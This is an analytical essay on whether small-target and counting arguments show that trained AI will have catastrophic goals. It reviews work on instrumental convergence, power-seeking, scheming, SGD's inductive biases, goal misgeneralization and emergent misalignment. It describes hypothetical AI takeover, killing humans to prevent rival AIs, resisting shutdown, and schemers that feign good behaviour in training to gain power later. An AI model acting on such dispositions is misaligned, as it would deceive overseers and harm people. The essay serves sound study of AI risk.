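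Their simplest example is a universe made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which starts with ten 0s. Humans live in another region of ten bits, which the agent doesn't care about. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and it can use one unit to flip a bit. If it leaves the humans alone, it has to burn five of its own bits to flip the other five, and ends with five 1s. If it burns the humans' ten bits instead, it can flip all of its own and end with ten.

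The general result has the same form. Let *u* be the best score the agent can get elsewhere without taking anything from the human region, and *v* a score it could get elsewhere with that region's resources. Let *Δ* be the most that the state of the human region can matter to the agent. If collecting the resources pays for itself and

*v* > *u* + *Δ*,

then every optimal plan takes resources from the human region. For an agent that is indifferent to the region, *Δ* is zero, so any gain at all is enough.

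Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that energy elsewhere in space doesn't make the Earth's energy worthless, and that a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. This answers people who think a powerful AI would ignore us because there is so much more energy in space. The AI would leave the Earth alone only if it would lose more than it gained by taking the Earth's resources. It would trade with humans for as long as trade brought it more than force would.

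The model doesn't explain how an agent would come to be indifferent to humans. A random draw would be an odd explanation, because if the agent's weight for each region were drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance of a weight of exactly zero would be nil. Designers produce indifference far more easily by writing a goal, such as winning at chess, that doesn't mention people.

Caring about the human region does not make it safe. In the bit universe, an agent that gives the region a large weight sets many of its bits to 1 and burns the rest, while an agent that gives it a small weight burns them all. Any agent with a positive weight leaves at most one bit at 0, whatever pattern the humans preferred, so the result doesn't depend on how likely each weight is. But every agent in the example wants 1s rather than the pattern that humans like. Benson-Tilsen and Soares justify this by saying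 that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. They assume this independence, which is close to what the bridge premise asserts.

They acknowledge other limits. Their agent is a perfect maximizer that knows more or less everything and stands outside the universe it acts on. The model can therefore represent the agent's death only crudely, and it supports Omohundro's claims about resources better than his claims about survival.

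#### Relabelled goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and his co-authors do study what holds for most goals. Their agent moves between the states of a small world and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. They ask what the best policy would be for most ways of assigning the rewards.

Suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among nine others. If ten different rewards are assigned to the ten states and shuffled in every possible way, "off" has the highest reward in one tenth of the shuffled versions. In the other nine tenths, a robot that cares enough about the long run does best to stay on. The general theorem covers cases where one choice keeps open a copy of all the options that the other offers, plus some more. For any reward function, the choice with more options is at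 least as good in at least half of the shuffled versions.

The theorem has the advantage of not requiring anyone to pick a single distribution of rewards. But it gives each relabelling equal weight, which is the principle of indifference again. Designers who want the off switch to work will try to give "off" a high reward when someone presses the switch, rather than shuffle the rewards. The theorem has no bearing on whether they will succeed.

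The result also depends on how the model divides the world into states. If the robot could be off in any of nine rooms, and the model counted each as a separate final state, there would be nine ways to be off and nine ways to be on. The bias would vanish, even though the robot and its switch had not changed. Turner later criticised people who use counting arguments to predict the goals of trained systems.

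#### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow explicitly adopts the random draw. He supposes that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over any other, and works out which choices the agent would then be more likely to make. He asks whether instrumental convergence supports Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

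He finds that the agent is biased toward choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its present desires, and choices that give it more choices later. To illustrate the first bias, suppose the agent has three options. One leads to a certain outcome, and each of the other two is a coin flip between two outcomes. If the values of all five outcomes are drawn independently from the same bell curve, the certain option is best about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias. The value of a coin flip is the average of two values, and averages are less often extreme than single values, so each coin flip is less likely to be the best option.

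Gallow does not find a bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and concludes that the biases give Bostrom's view weak support at best. This is because random desires have no pattern like the chess robot's. The robot avoids being switched off because there is no chess in any future where it is off. An agent with random desires might most prefer a future in which it is off, or one in which it owns nothing.

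His result seriously weakens any attempt to derive catastrophe from random goals and instrumental convergence alone. It does not affect Omohundro's argument, because nobody would choose a chess robot's goal at random. Goals that people give to machines usually require the machine to get something done, and electricity, money and time are obviously useful for that.

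## Which conclusions need which reading

Gallow gets only weak support for catastrophe out of random desires, while Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous without any randomness. Both can be right, because people draw at least four conclusions from the small-target argument, of roughly rising strength:

- **No guarantee.** High intelligence does not guarantee acceptable goals.
- **No accident.** Acceptable goals will not appear unless something favours them.
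- **Probable miss.** The attempts that developers actually make will probably miss.
- **Catastrophe.** A miss will be catastrophic.

A person can accept any of these and still reject the next.

### No guarantee

The conclusion that high intelligence does not guarantee acceptable goals requires only that one highly intelligent agent with unacceptable goals could exist, because a single counterexample defeats a guarantee. The orthogonality thesis is a much stronger claim, since it covers almost every goal.

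Arbital has a simple argument for the premise. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no trouble working out how to make a great many. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could follow the same reasoning without being paid. Anyone who rejects this argument has to explain why the agent's desire for paperclips would stop it from reasoning as well as we do when we want the money. Moral knowledge might make the difference if knowing what is right always motivates an agent to some degree, but Bostrom points out that the agent could have another desire strong enough to override that motivation.

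This conclusion doesn't depend on how many such agents are possible or how anyone would come to build one, so it needs neither reading.

### No accident

This conclusion needs a small target and a build process that isn't biased towards it. Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019) prove a theorem of this form in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*. Their search looks through a finite set of candidates for members of a target set, guided by an information resource such as a dataset. They define bias as the search's average success rate over the datasets it might receive, minus the success rate of a uniform draw. If the bias towards a target is zero, each try succeeds exactly as often as a uniform draw would.

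A process can meet that condition without being random. Suppose a firm selects strongly for AI designs that use little electricity. If electricity use is unrelated to an AI's ultimate goals, this selection doesn't change the odds of an acceptable goal. The random-sampling reading is therefore sufficient for this conclusion, but it assumes more than is necessary.

Even if bias averages zero across datasets, a few datasets can work very well, but the theorems limit how many. If the target's share is 1 in 65,536, at most 1 dataset in 32,768 can raise the success rate to a half or more. Developers could succeed by picking one of those, but they would need to know what to look for or be very lucky.

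The conclusion has "something" where the original argument has "someone". Much of the optimism about trained systems depends on this difference, because human-written text might make acceptable goals more likely even if nobody put it in the training data for that purpose.

### How strongly a process can favour a goal

To forecast a probable miss, we have to know how far the build process departs from a draw. Let r be the largest factor by which the process makes any goal more likely than the reference measure μ does. Then P(g) ≤ r · μ(g) for every goal g, and adding this up over the set A of acceptable goals gives

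P(the AI's goal is in A) ≤ r · μ(A).

When r is 1, the process is the random draw. If the target's share is one in a billion and r is at most a million, the chance of an acceptable goal is at most one in a thousand. But if r is a billion, the bound allows any probability up to 1. So without a limit on r, a small target doesn't show that an acceptable goal is unlikely.

It is hard to limit r for a process that learns or selects effectively. The builders who tested an AI in twenty of thirty kinds of situation had already reached an r of about a million. A method that reliably installs whatever goal its users choose has the largest r possible, and Arbital treats the existence of such a method as a separate claim, "value loadability". (A different reference measure changes both r and the target's share. The bound still holds, though it may become more or less useful.)

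A defender doesn't have to limit r, however. The bridge premise requires only that the process not favour *acceptable* goals too strongly. It allows any degree of bias towards other goals, such as making paperclips. A defender can therefore argue for a probable miss by showing either that the process doesn't concentrate much on any goals, which is close to the random-sampling reading, or that it concentrates on the wrong ones, which is the optimization-process reading.

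### A million goals and sixteen good ones

Suppose a goal consists of twenty yes-or-no features, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible goals. An acceptable goal must have the right setting for sixteen particular features, and the other four don't matter, so 2⁴ = 16 goals are acceptable. A uniform random draw picks one of them 1 time in 65,536.

A search that settles twelve of the sixteen important features and leaves everything else to chance narrows the field to 256 goals. If it settles all twelve correctly, those 256 include all 16 acceptable goals, and it succeeds 6.25% of the time. If it gets any of the twelve wrong, it excludes every acceptable goal and always fails. A search that settles fifteen correctly narrows the field to 32 goals, including all 16 acceptable ones, and succeeds half the time.

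Both 256-goal searches narrow the field equally, so r is 4,096 and the bound is 6.25% for both. One search sometimes works and the other can't only because they narrow the field in different directions.

Montañez and colleagues show that this trade-off is general. A search's biases add up to zero over all targets of a given size, so a search biased towards some targets must be biased against others. They give the example of a shopper who skips the underripe and overripe bananas and brings home more good ones than a shopper who grabs any ten. The same habit would work badly if she wanted brown bananas for baking.

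Searches that favour any particular target are also rare. In *Decomposable Probability-of-Success Metrics in Algorithmic Search*, Sam, Williams and colleagues (2020) prove that if a uniform draw succeeds with probability p, a given search can reach a success rate of q on at most p/q of the targets of the same size. The 256-goal search can therefore reach 6.25% on at most 1 in 4,096 sets of sixteen goals. The actual proportion is about 1 in 10⁵⁸, because all sixteen goals have to be among the 256. *The Famine of Forte* (2016), which proves an earlier form of this result, concludes that people need insight or extra information, such as knowledge of the subject, to find problems on which their algorithm does well.

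These theorems would show that the developers' search almost certainly points away from human values only if the human target were a random pick from all possible targets. That is the random-sampling assumption again, applied to searches instead of goals. But developers choose a search with a target already in mind. Montañez and colleagues report a similar objection to the No Free Lunch theorems, that people tailor their algorithms to the problems they actually have.

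### The random draw as a baseline

Defenders can say that they meant the random draw as a baseline to show how much aiming somebody has to do, not as a forecast. Sam and colleagues measure a search's advantage over a uniform draw in bits, with each bit doubling the chance of success. In the example, the 256-goal search that includes all the acceptable goals has a 12-bit advantage, the 32-goal search has 15 bits, and certain success would take 16.

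This is a legitimate use of the draw, and it can rule out some plans. Suppose the builders can influence an AI's goal only through a dial with 1,024 settings, and a random setting does no better than a uniform draw. Then the best setting succeeds at most 1,024 times as often as the average one, which in the example puts its success rate below 1.6%. Ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 settings, so anyone who proposes to make a powerful AI safe with only ten such choices has to explain where the rest of the information will come from.

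The objection is that the number of bits does not measure how hard they are to supply. The owner of a safe can enter its 20-bit combination in seconds, while a court may spend months deciding whether a defendant is guilty, which is only one bit. The difficulty depends on what people already know and what means they have of using that knowledge.

I find no way around this objection for the defender, so the baseline can support "no accident" but not "probable miss".

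MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* uses the random-draw baseline explicitly. It considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, given only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technical goal, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation. It argues that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. If so, a plan's success at its goal is no evidence that it is safe, and something else has to make it safe. But this becomes a forecast only if a real AI's plans resemble such a draw. A commenter on the essay preferred a sample from the simple configurations that make few errors in training. That is closer to what developers do, but whether it improves the outlook depends on what goals such configurations tend to have.

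Predicting that a particular build process will probably miss the target therefore requires facts about that process: which criterion it uses, which cases it tests and which goals it reaches most easily.

### Why a miss might not be a catastrophe

If an AI is powerful enough, missing the target leads by definition to a future that humans couldn't endorse. It remains open whether the AI will have that much power, and whether such a future would be catastrophic or only disappointing.

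The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has broken the argument for catastrophe into six claims, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates. By 2070:

1. People will be able to build powerful AI agents at a feasible cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
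4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Only the claim about alignment resembles the small-target argument, but it compares how hard two kinds of agent are to build, not how many goals of each kind exist.

Thorstad objects mainly to the step from misalignment to disempowerment. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would have much to fear from it. He also distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about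 other people, fairness and the law. Anyone arguing for catastrophe has to show that an AI would care far too little about human disempowerment, or want something else so much that it outweighed the harm.

This is a good objection to anyone who concludes that an AI would be catastrophic just because it is not perfectly aligned. The bank example is less reassuring, since it relies on scruples the AI may not have.

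In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith makes the answer depend on how easily the AI could take over. He considers how content it is with its best peaceful option, how averse it is to the means of taking over, how much it dreads a failed attempt and how much it wants power. If takeover is very easy and there are many routes to it, the AI has little fear of failing and can avoid any route it objects to, so even a slight desire for power may be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it would always have a use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that one such preference needn't decide what the AI does when takeover is risky or most routes are closed.

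He also thinks that an AI with exactly the right long-term goals might take over if it easily could. If so, a takeover alone would not show that the builders had failed to give it the right goals.

*But why would the AI kill us?* gives a reason for a powerful AI to kill people even if it has little use for their atoms. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival. Killing everyone may be easier than making everything robust against whatever they build next. This worry is plausible, but the AI could also address it by controlling the supply of computer chips. The argument therefore also has to assume that the AI cares so little about people that it would kill them whenever that was slightly easier.

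### Tolerance for near misses

So far, a goal with fifteen of the sixteen important features has counted as a complete failure. That matches Yudkowsky's claim that losing one part of human value, such as boredom, can ruin everything. If some mistakes are tolerable, the chances of success change by very different amounts for different processes.

| How the process sets the sixteen important features | No mistakes allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
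|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | 0.0015% | 0.026% | 0.21% |
| Twelve correctly, four at random | 6.25% | 31% | 69% |
| Eleven correctly, one wrongly, four at random | 0 | 6.25% | 31% |
| Twelve wrongly, four at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each correctly 90% of the time, independently | 19% | 51% | 79% |

The "no guarantee" conclusion holds under any sensible tolerance, since a paperclip maximizer is not a near miss. The "no accident" conclusion also holds, because a uniform draw still misses the target 99.8% of the time even though allowing two mistakes makes it 137 times larger. A forecast of a probable miss depends much more on the tolerance. With two mistakes allowed, the process that is 90% reliable goes from usually failing to usually succeeding, but the tolerance doesn't help a search aimed in the wrong direction.

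Whether a near miss is tolerable depends on how the error is spread across possible futures. Suppose humans and an AI each score every future from 0 to 100, and their scores never differ by more than 3 points. The AI may overrate its favourite future by 3 points and underrate the humans' favourite by 3, so humans will score its choice at most 6 points below their own favourite, however powerful the AI is. Now suppose the scores agree except on one future in a million, which humans score 0 and the AI scores above all others. An AI that can compare every future will choose that one. An AI that can compare only a thousand, picked at random, has about a 0.1% chance of coming across it.

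This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect depends critically on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the true goal (the tail of the gap distribution). When such gaps are common enough, pushing the measure higher can harm the true goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes milder and more dangerous forms of the law. A basketball team that drafts players by height alone is an example of a milder form, where statistics can correct for much of the error. In the more dangerous form, a system's behaviour changes sharply as it becomes more powerful, often with little warning.

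*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) states the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. It distinguishes this from a quantitative version, which would estimate how much optimization causes harm and how that amount depends on the goal. A forecast of catastrophe from a real AI needs at least a rough quantitative version, because no real AI will pursue its goal without limit.

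Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong long-term goals could produce a nearly worthless world if an AI optimized for them extremely hard. But he wants developers to build AI systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power, rather than an AI they would trust to run the future without correction. He thinks this target leaves more room for error. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it makes some mistakes no human would make. In the same way, an AI's motives could be quite alien, as long as they led to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually met.

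He admits that this tolerance has limits. If developers teach an AI not to lie, it may find a way to take over without lying, and the more routes it has, the less any list of prohibitions will help. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain AI systems that are smarter than humans.

The argument has to assume the same tolerance throughout. If only an exact match counts as acceptable, the target is tiny and a miss is likely, but many misses will be harmless, like the AI that overvalues green tea. If every harmless error counts as acceptable, a miss is much more serious, but the target is larger and developers are more likely to hit it. An argument that uses the exact target to show that a miss is likely and the larger target to show that a miss is fatal has not shown that any single kind of miss is both likely and fatal.

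## Whether training resembles a draw or a search

How likely builders are to miss the target depends on how they build. Developers of current AI systems mostly train neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The developers choose the training data and the architecture (the network's general layout), but the training process sets the weights.

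### How gradient descent selects a network

Training starts from random weights, so the network's first answers are useless. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the answers are on the training examples. For each weight, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then changes all the weights a little:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss.

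Repeating this many times is called gradient descent. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a small random batch of examples for each step. The procedure is a directed search for low loss, but each step makes only a small change to the current network.

Low loss rarely determines what the network will do on inputs unlike its training data, because most networks have far more weights than they need to fit that data. The dog that fetches the newspaper from the doormat can be modelled as a network with two weights. Its eagerness to fetch an object is *a* if the object is a newspaper, plus *b* if the object is on the doormat. In training, every object is a newspaper on the doormat and the right eagerness is 1, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the dog fetches newspapers wherever they are, but with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, it fetches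 anything on the doormat.

Gradient descent raises the two weights equally, because the loss depends only on their sum. Starting from zero, it stops when each weight is one half. If the mat's signal is twice as strong, so that eagerness is *a* + 2*b*, gradient descent raises *b* twice as fast as *a*. It stops at *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4, and the mat accounts for 80% of the dog's eagerness. The dog ends up caring mostly about the mat because the mat is easier to notice, regardless of how many possible dogs love mats.

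Luck matters too if the starting weights are random. In the version with equal signals, a dog that starts at *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0 is 0.4 short, so each weight rises by 0.2 and training ends at 0.8 and 0.2. The search corrects the sum of the weights but leaves the difference between them at its starting value of 0.6.

### Carlsmith's counting argument for scheming

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines an argument that the part of an AI's goals that training leaves open will tend to turn out badly. Scheming here means performing well in training as a way of gaining power later. For instance, a schemer might behave well because it expects training to change its goals if it doesn't.

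Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins, where reward is the feedback score that training pushes up. At least four kinds of AI would score well:

| What the AI wants | Why it scores well in training |
|---|---|
| Gold coins | They are what earns reward |
| Round gold things | The only ones it meets in training are coins |
| Reward itself | Collecting coins brings reward |
| Paperclips, staples, happiness or almost anything else, over the long term | It expects a good score to help it gain power later |

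The first three kinds need fairly specific goals, while the fourth, schemers, can have almost any long-term goal, provided scheming is a good way to get power. In this sense there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

The argument about schemers is more sophisticated than the plain small-target argument, which Carlsmith compares to saying that cars must be very hard to build because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. The schemer argument starts from the premise that training is a powerful search, and it counts only the AI systems that survive that search. But it still assumes that the choice among the survivors is something like a draw.

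Carlsmith does not rely on what he calls the strict counting argument, which infers that a model is probably a schemer directly from there being more possible schemers than non-schemers. Suppose Bob ate out in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If he much prefers Mexican food, the ratio is weak evidence of where he ate. SGD might likewise favour one class of AI over another, however many members each has.

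Carlsmith gives more weight to a hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for an AI to end up a schemer and still score well, so without a reason to think training won't select one, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals that lead to scheming matters here, but it doesn't determine how likely scheming is. An AI might also perform well because it wants the lab's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith wouldn't give that possibility the same weight, since only one odd goal leads to it. He admits that the hazy argument is unprincipled and wonders whether it moves him partly because people around him take scheming seriously.

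His arithmetic shows how little a large count may matter. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and one step of gradient descent can halve the number of possible goals. A hundred extra steps would then cancel the schemers' advantage, and he believes that training a very large network may take more than a million. However, the extra steps help only if something in training favours non-schemers, and nothing pushes SGD to take them if both kinds score exactly the same.

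Carlsmith thinks non-schemers probably have some advantage, because a schemer has to spend effort working out that it should play along and watching for a chance to stop. In his toy estimate, this extra reasoning takes at least 10 of the 10,000 steps that a network can fit into one answer, or 0.1%. A schemer can have a simpler goal, but he estimates that this saves no more than a millionth of the network's weights. These figures are very rough, and he doubts that either effect is necessarily large enough to matter. Overall, he thinks there is about a 25% chance that using standard methods to train a goal-directed AI somewhat better than humans would produce a schemer. That estimate also draws on arguments about the path training takes, such as the worry that some schemer-like goal will be closer to the AI's current goal than any harmless one that scores as well.

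### The parallel argument about memorizing

In February 2024, Belrose and Pope replied with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. On new examples, a network that has learned a general rule must behave in a specific way, while one that has only memorized its training examples can do almost anything. By this reasoning, there are more memorizers than generalizers, so other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a memorizer.

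Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trains on only 992 problems. The number of ways to answer all the problems while getting those 992 right has about 430 million digits. If each way were equally likely, the trained network would get a new problem right about once in 19,999 tries, but such networks do learn to add.

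Networks that fit the training data but fail on new data do exist. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks with an extra reward for failing on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training data and did no better than chance on new data. Many had weights close to those of an ordinary network that got 98.5% of new examples right, so ordinary training passed close to bad networks without stopping at one.

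Belrose and Pope say both arguments misuse the principle of indifference. Dice land on each face equally often because people make them that way. The same dice almost never come to rest on a corner, although a corner is as good an orientation as any other.

They also consider defending the counting argument with a proposal from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who applies the principle of indifference only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the outcome. If an AI had a separate "goal slot" that explained everything it did, one might spread probability evenly over the goals the slot could hold rather than over the AI's possible behaviours. They answer that trained networks are unlikely to have such a slot, because machinery that could serve any goal takes a lot of resources to build and maintain. On their view, a goal is mostly a convenient summary of how a system behaves.

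To show that an objective inside a system need not be its goal, they imagine a hospital program that asks a language model for many surgical plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the lowest. With more plans to choose from, the program would find ones that exploit the scoring, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It would not start blackmailing administrators. The example does make scheming look less natural. But the patient still goes without surgery because a search followed a faulty criterion, so the example offers little reassurance to anyone worried about the optimization-process reading.

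Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody refutes the strict argument, because an inference that fails so badly for addition can't be trusted for goals. But removing a reason to expect schemers doesn't show that they are rare. The low estimate depends on further claims about what SGD favours, which Belrose and Pope give only briefly. One is that networks prefer slowly varying functions, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply on a subtle cue.

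### Which things to count

Defenders first complained that Carlsmith had not endorsed the strict version and had raised much the same objection to it himself. Belrose and Pope knew this because he had told them when he commented on a draft. They answer that the hazy version can be parodied too. Because there were "lots of ways" to memorize, many researchers were inclined for years to think that networks would do so, and this turned out to be false.

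Carlsmith replied that those researchers had not been foolish, because someone who knew nothing about SGD's preferences should have taken the possibility of memorizing seriously. Learning that it doesn't happen is like learning that Bob, in a city full of cinemas, went to play golf. We learn something about Bob's taste in leisure but little about where he eats. To apply the lesson to scheming, someone has to name a property that SGD favours and that schemers lack. "Behaves the same on new examples" is not such a property, because a schemer pursues the same goal during training and afterwards.

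I think Carlsmith is right about this. The networks in the addition example answered new problems correctly, and a schemer would too, since it wants to look good. So success on ordinary test questions can't distinguish the two hypotheses. But Carlsmith also concedes a lot when he says that any real evidence about which solutions SGD tends to select can quickly swamp the count, and that he would be happy to give counting arguments less attention.

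Another group of defenders said that the critics had counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose version of the argument Carlsmith cites, agreed that counting functions (complete patterns of answers) is invalid, but said he had meant settings of the weights. Counting settings favours simple functions, much as counting programs favours short descriptions, because a simple function leaves more of the weights free to take any value. It therefore predicts that networks will generalize, as they do.

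This answer avoids the parody, but it can no longer rely on the original argument's obvious premise that many long-term goals could motivate a schemer. It has to assume instead that more settings of the weights produce schemers than honest AI systems. That is not at all obvious, since it depends on how much of the network each kind of mind would use.

In the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, one commenter tried to supply the missing premise by arguing that "The goal is" is a shorter specification than "The goal is helpfulness", and that if nothing follows "is", whatever happens to be in memory will become the goal. On this view, the simplest AI has an arbitrary goal, so the simplicity and counting arguments support the same conclusion. But the argument works only if the AI has a slot for its goal and the rest of the system works perfectly with arbitrary contents in that slot.

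A sceptic in the same discussion asked what counting adds once some possibilities weigh more than others. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, yet a guess close to 0.6 is very safe. The reply was that one can always multiply the count by the weights, and that most goals are still misaligned under every reasonable weighting. This repeats the earlier defence that the target is small under almost any measure, and it has the same gap, because training may not draw from any of those measures.

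Alex Turner, whose theorem about power-seeking relies on shuffling rewards, sided with the critics in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). The memo quotes a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay at length, with light edits, and Turner counts his own papers among the irrelevant counting arguments. He says a repaired argument would have to estimate how much of the volume of weight space leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. He also rejects Hubinger's defence, because he doesn't believe anyone understands weight space well enough to make that estimate.

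Turner limits his conclusion to networks that developers train on text and then adjust lightly with human feedback. He leaves out systems that people deliberately train to act on their own, which are among the things he worries about, and he doesn't argue that alignment is easy. A forum post of May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, still applies the counting argument to superintelligent AI, but only "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome.

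### Experiments that compare training with random sampling

If Hubinger is right about what to count, the question becomes whether gradient descent picks settings of the weights roughly in proportion to their number. In the two-weight dog, it does so exactly. One way to produce dogs is to draw both weights repeatedly from the same bell curve around zero and keep only the pairs that add up to 1. Another is to draw one pair and let gradient descent adjust it until it adds up to 1. Both methods produce the same spread of dogs, because gradient descent leaves the difference between the weights unchanged, and in the draw that difference is independent of the sum.

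Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether something similar holds for real networks. Their networks sorted items such as film reviews or images of digits into two classes. For each experiment they trained between ten thousand and a million copies from different random starts, usually stopping each copy as soon as it fitted all the training examples. They then recorded how each copy labelled a set of new examples, and treated copies with identical labels as the same function.

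They compared how often SGD found each function with how often random weights would produce it, given a perfect fit to the training data. Drawing random weights until they fitted the data would have taken far too long, so they used a mathematical approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. The two sets of probabilities matched closely. Under the random draw, some functions that fitted the data were hundreds of orders of magnitude more likely than others, and SGD mostly found the few most likely ones, which were simple and did well on new data. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had reported a similar result.

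Mingard and colleagues infer that the preference for good functions comes mainly from how the architecture turns weights into behaviour. The training method adds smaller effects, which depend on details such as the number of examples in each batch.

Chiang and colleagues (2022) replaced gradient descent with a "guess and check" method, which repeatedly draws random weights until a network fits the training data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) reports that the resulting networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent, at least on very simple tasks. *Neural Redshift* (2024) also attributes this to the architecture. Ordinary networks with random weights already compute simple functions, and the result disappeared when the researchers used an architecture built without a bias toward simple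 functions.

Later work first contradicted this and then partly explained the conflict. Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated guess and check with up to 32 training examples and got worse networks than SGD did, according to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026). Peleg and Hein attributed the earlier success to how Chiang and colleagues had set the starting weights and scaled the loss. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much more data and a method from molecular physics, and found that typical well-fitting networks often did as well as SGD's on new data, or better.

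Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data made the difference. They trained networks with roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, almost all restricted to +1 or −1, on 30, 300 or 600 small images. Because 2⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰ networks are too many to check one by one, they estimated how many networks had each combination of training and test accuracy, using a random walk that steers away from combinations it has already visited often. SGD's advantage over a random well-fitting network generally shrank as the training set grew. So SGD's own bias matters when data are scarce, but the architecture accounts for more of the result as data become plentiful.

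The theoretical results are also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies a simplified problem, filling in missing numbers in a table by multiplying matrices. On this problem, guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider and is provably inferior to gradient descent, but it improves as the network gets deeper.

Scherlis and Belrose asked how likely it would be to draw a trained language model by chance. They started from the trained weights of Pythia 31M, a small model with about 31 million weights, and measured how far the weights could move in various directions before the model's predictions changed noticeably. From this they estimated that about 1 in 10^360,000,000 random sets of starting weights would behave almost exactly like the trained model.

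That number rules out a purely random draw, which nobody proposed. The relevant comparison is with other networks that fit the data equally well, and the paper offers much less evidence about that. A poisoned image classifier occupied less volume than a normal one, as it should if training favours behaviour that many parameter settings produce. Scherlis and Belrose find their results broadly consistent with that idea, but say it's unclear how accurate their estimates are. They think the strongest version, in which training samples networks exactly in proportion to volume, is probably false for real networks.

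On this evidence, training is a search whose results often resemble a random draw from the weight settings that fit the data. Simple functions have vastly more of these settings, so this is very far from an even draw over functions. That counts heavily against the crude random-sampling reading, but it doesn't show whether the favoured functions include acceptable goals. The experiments used small networks, mostly for classifying images, and counted a function as good if it was correct on new examples of the same kind. Nobody has measured how much of the volume of weight space belongs to networks with goals.

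### Where trained goals go wrong

One can also check whether the errors of systems that learned the wrong goal are scattered or follow a pattern. In the standard early case, Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the AI ran to the right-hand end and ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization because the AI still played skilfully but pursued a different goal.

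A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that putting the coin somewhere else in just a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. An astronomical number of strange rules would also have fitted the mixed episodes, such as fetching the coin only in the exact levels where the AI had seen it moved, but the AI learned to fetch coins. It had gone wrong earlier because "go right" was simple and earned full marks. Both the error and its repair look like the results of a search that prefers simple rules.

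Emergent misalignment is a stranger case, since the training data had no obvious connection with the resulting behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving malicious advice. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

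In a control experiment, the user in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a security class, and the model learned to write the same code without becoming hostile elsewhere. So the hostility depended partly on what the examples suggested about the character of whoever was answering.

Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. It appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights, and in some cases 40% of the answers were misaligned. Researchers at OpenAI also reproduced the effect and identified a pattern of activity inside the model, which they called a toxic persona, that largely controlled the behaviour. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore the model.

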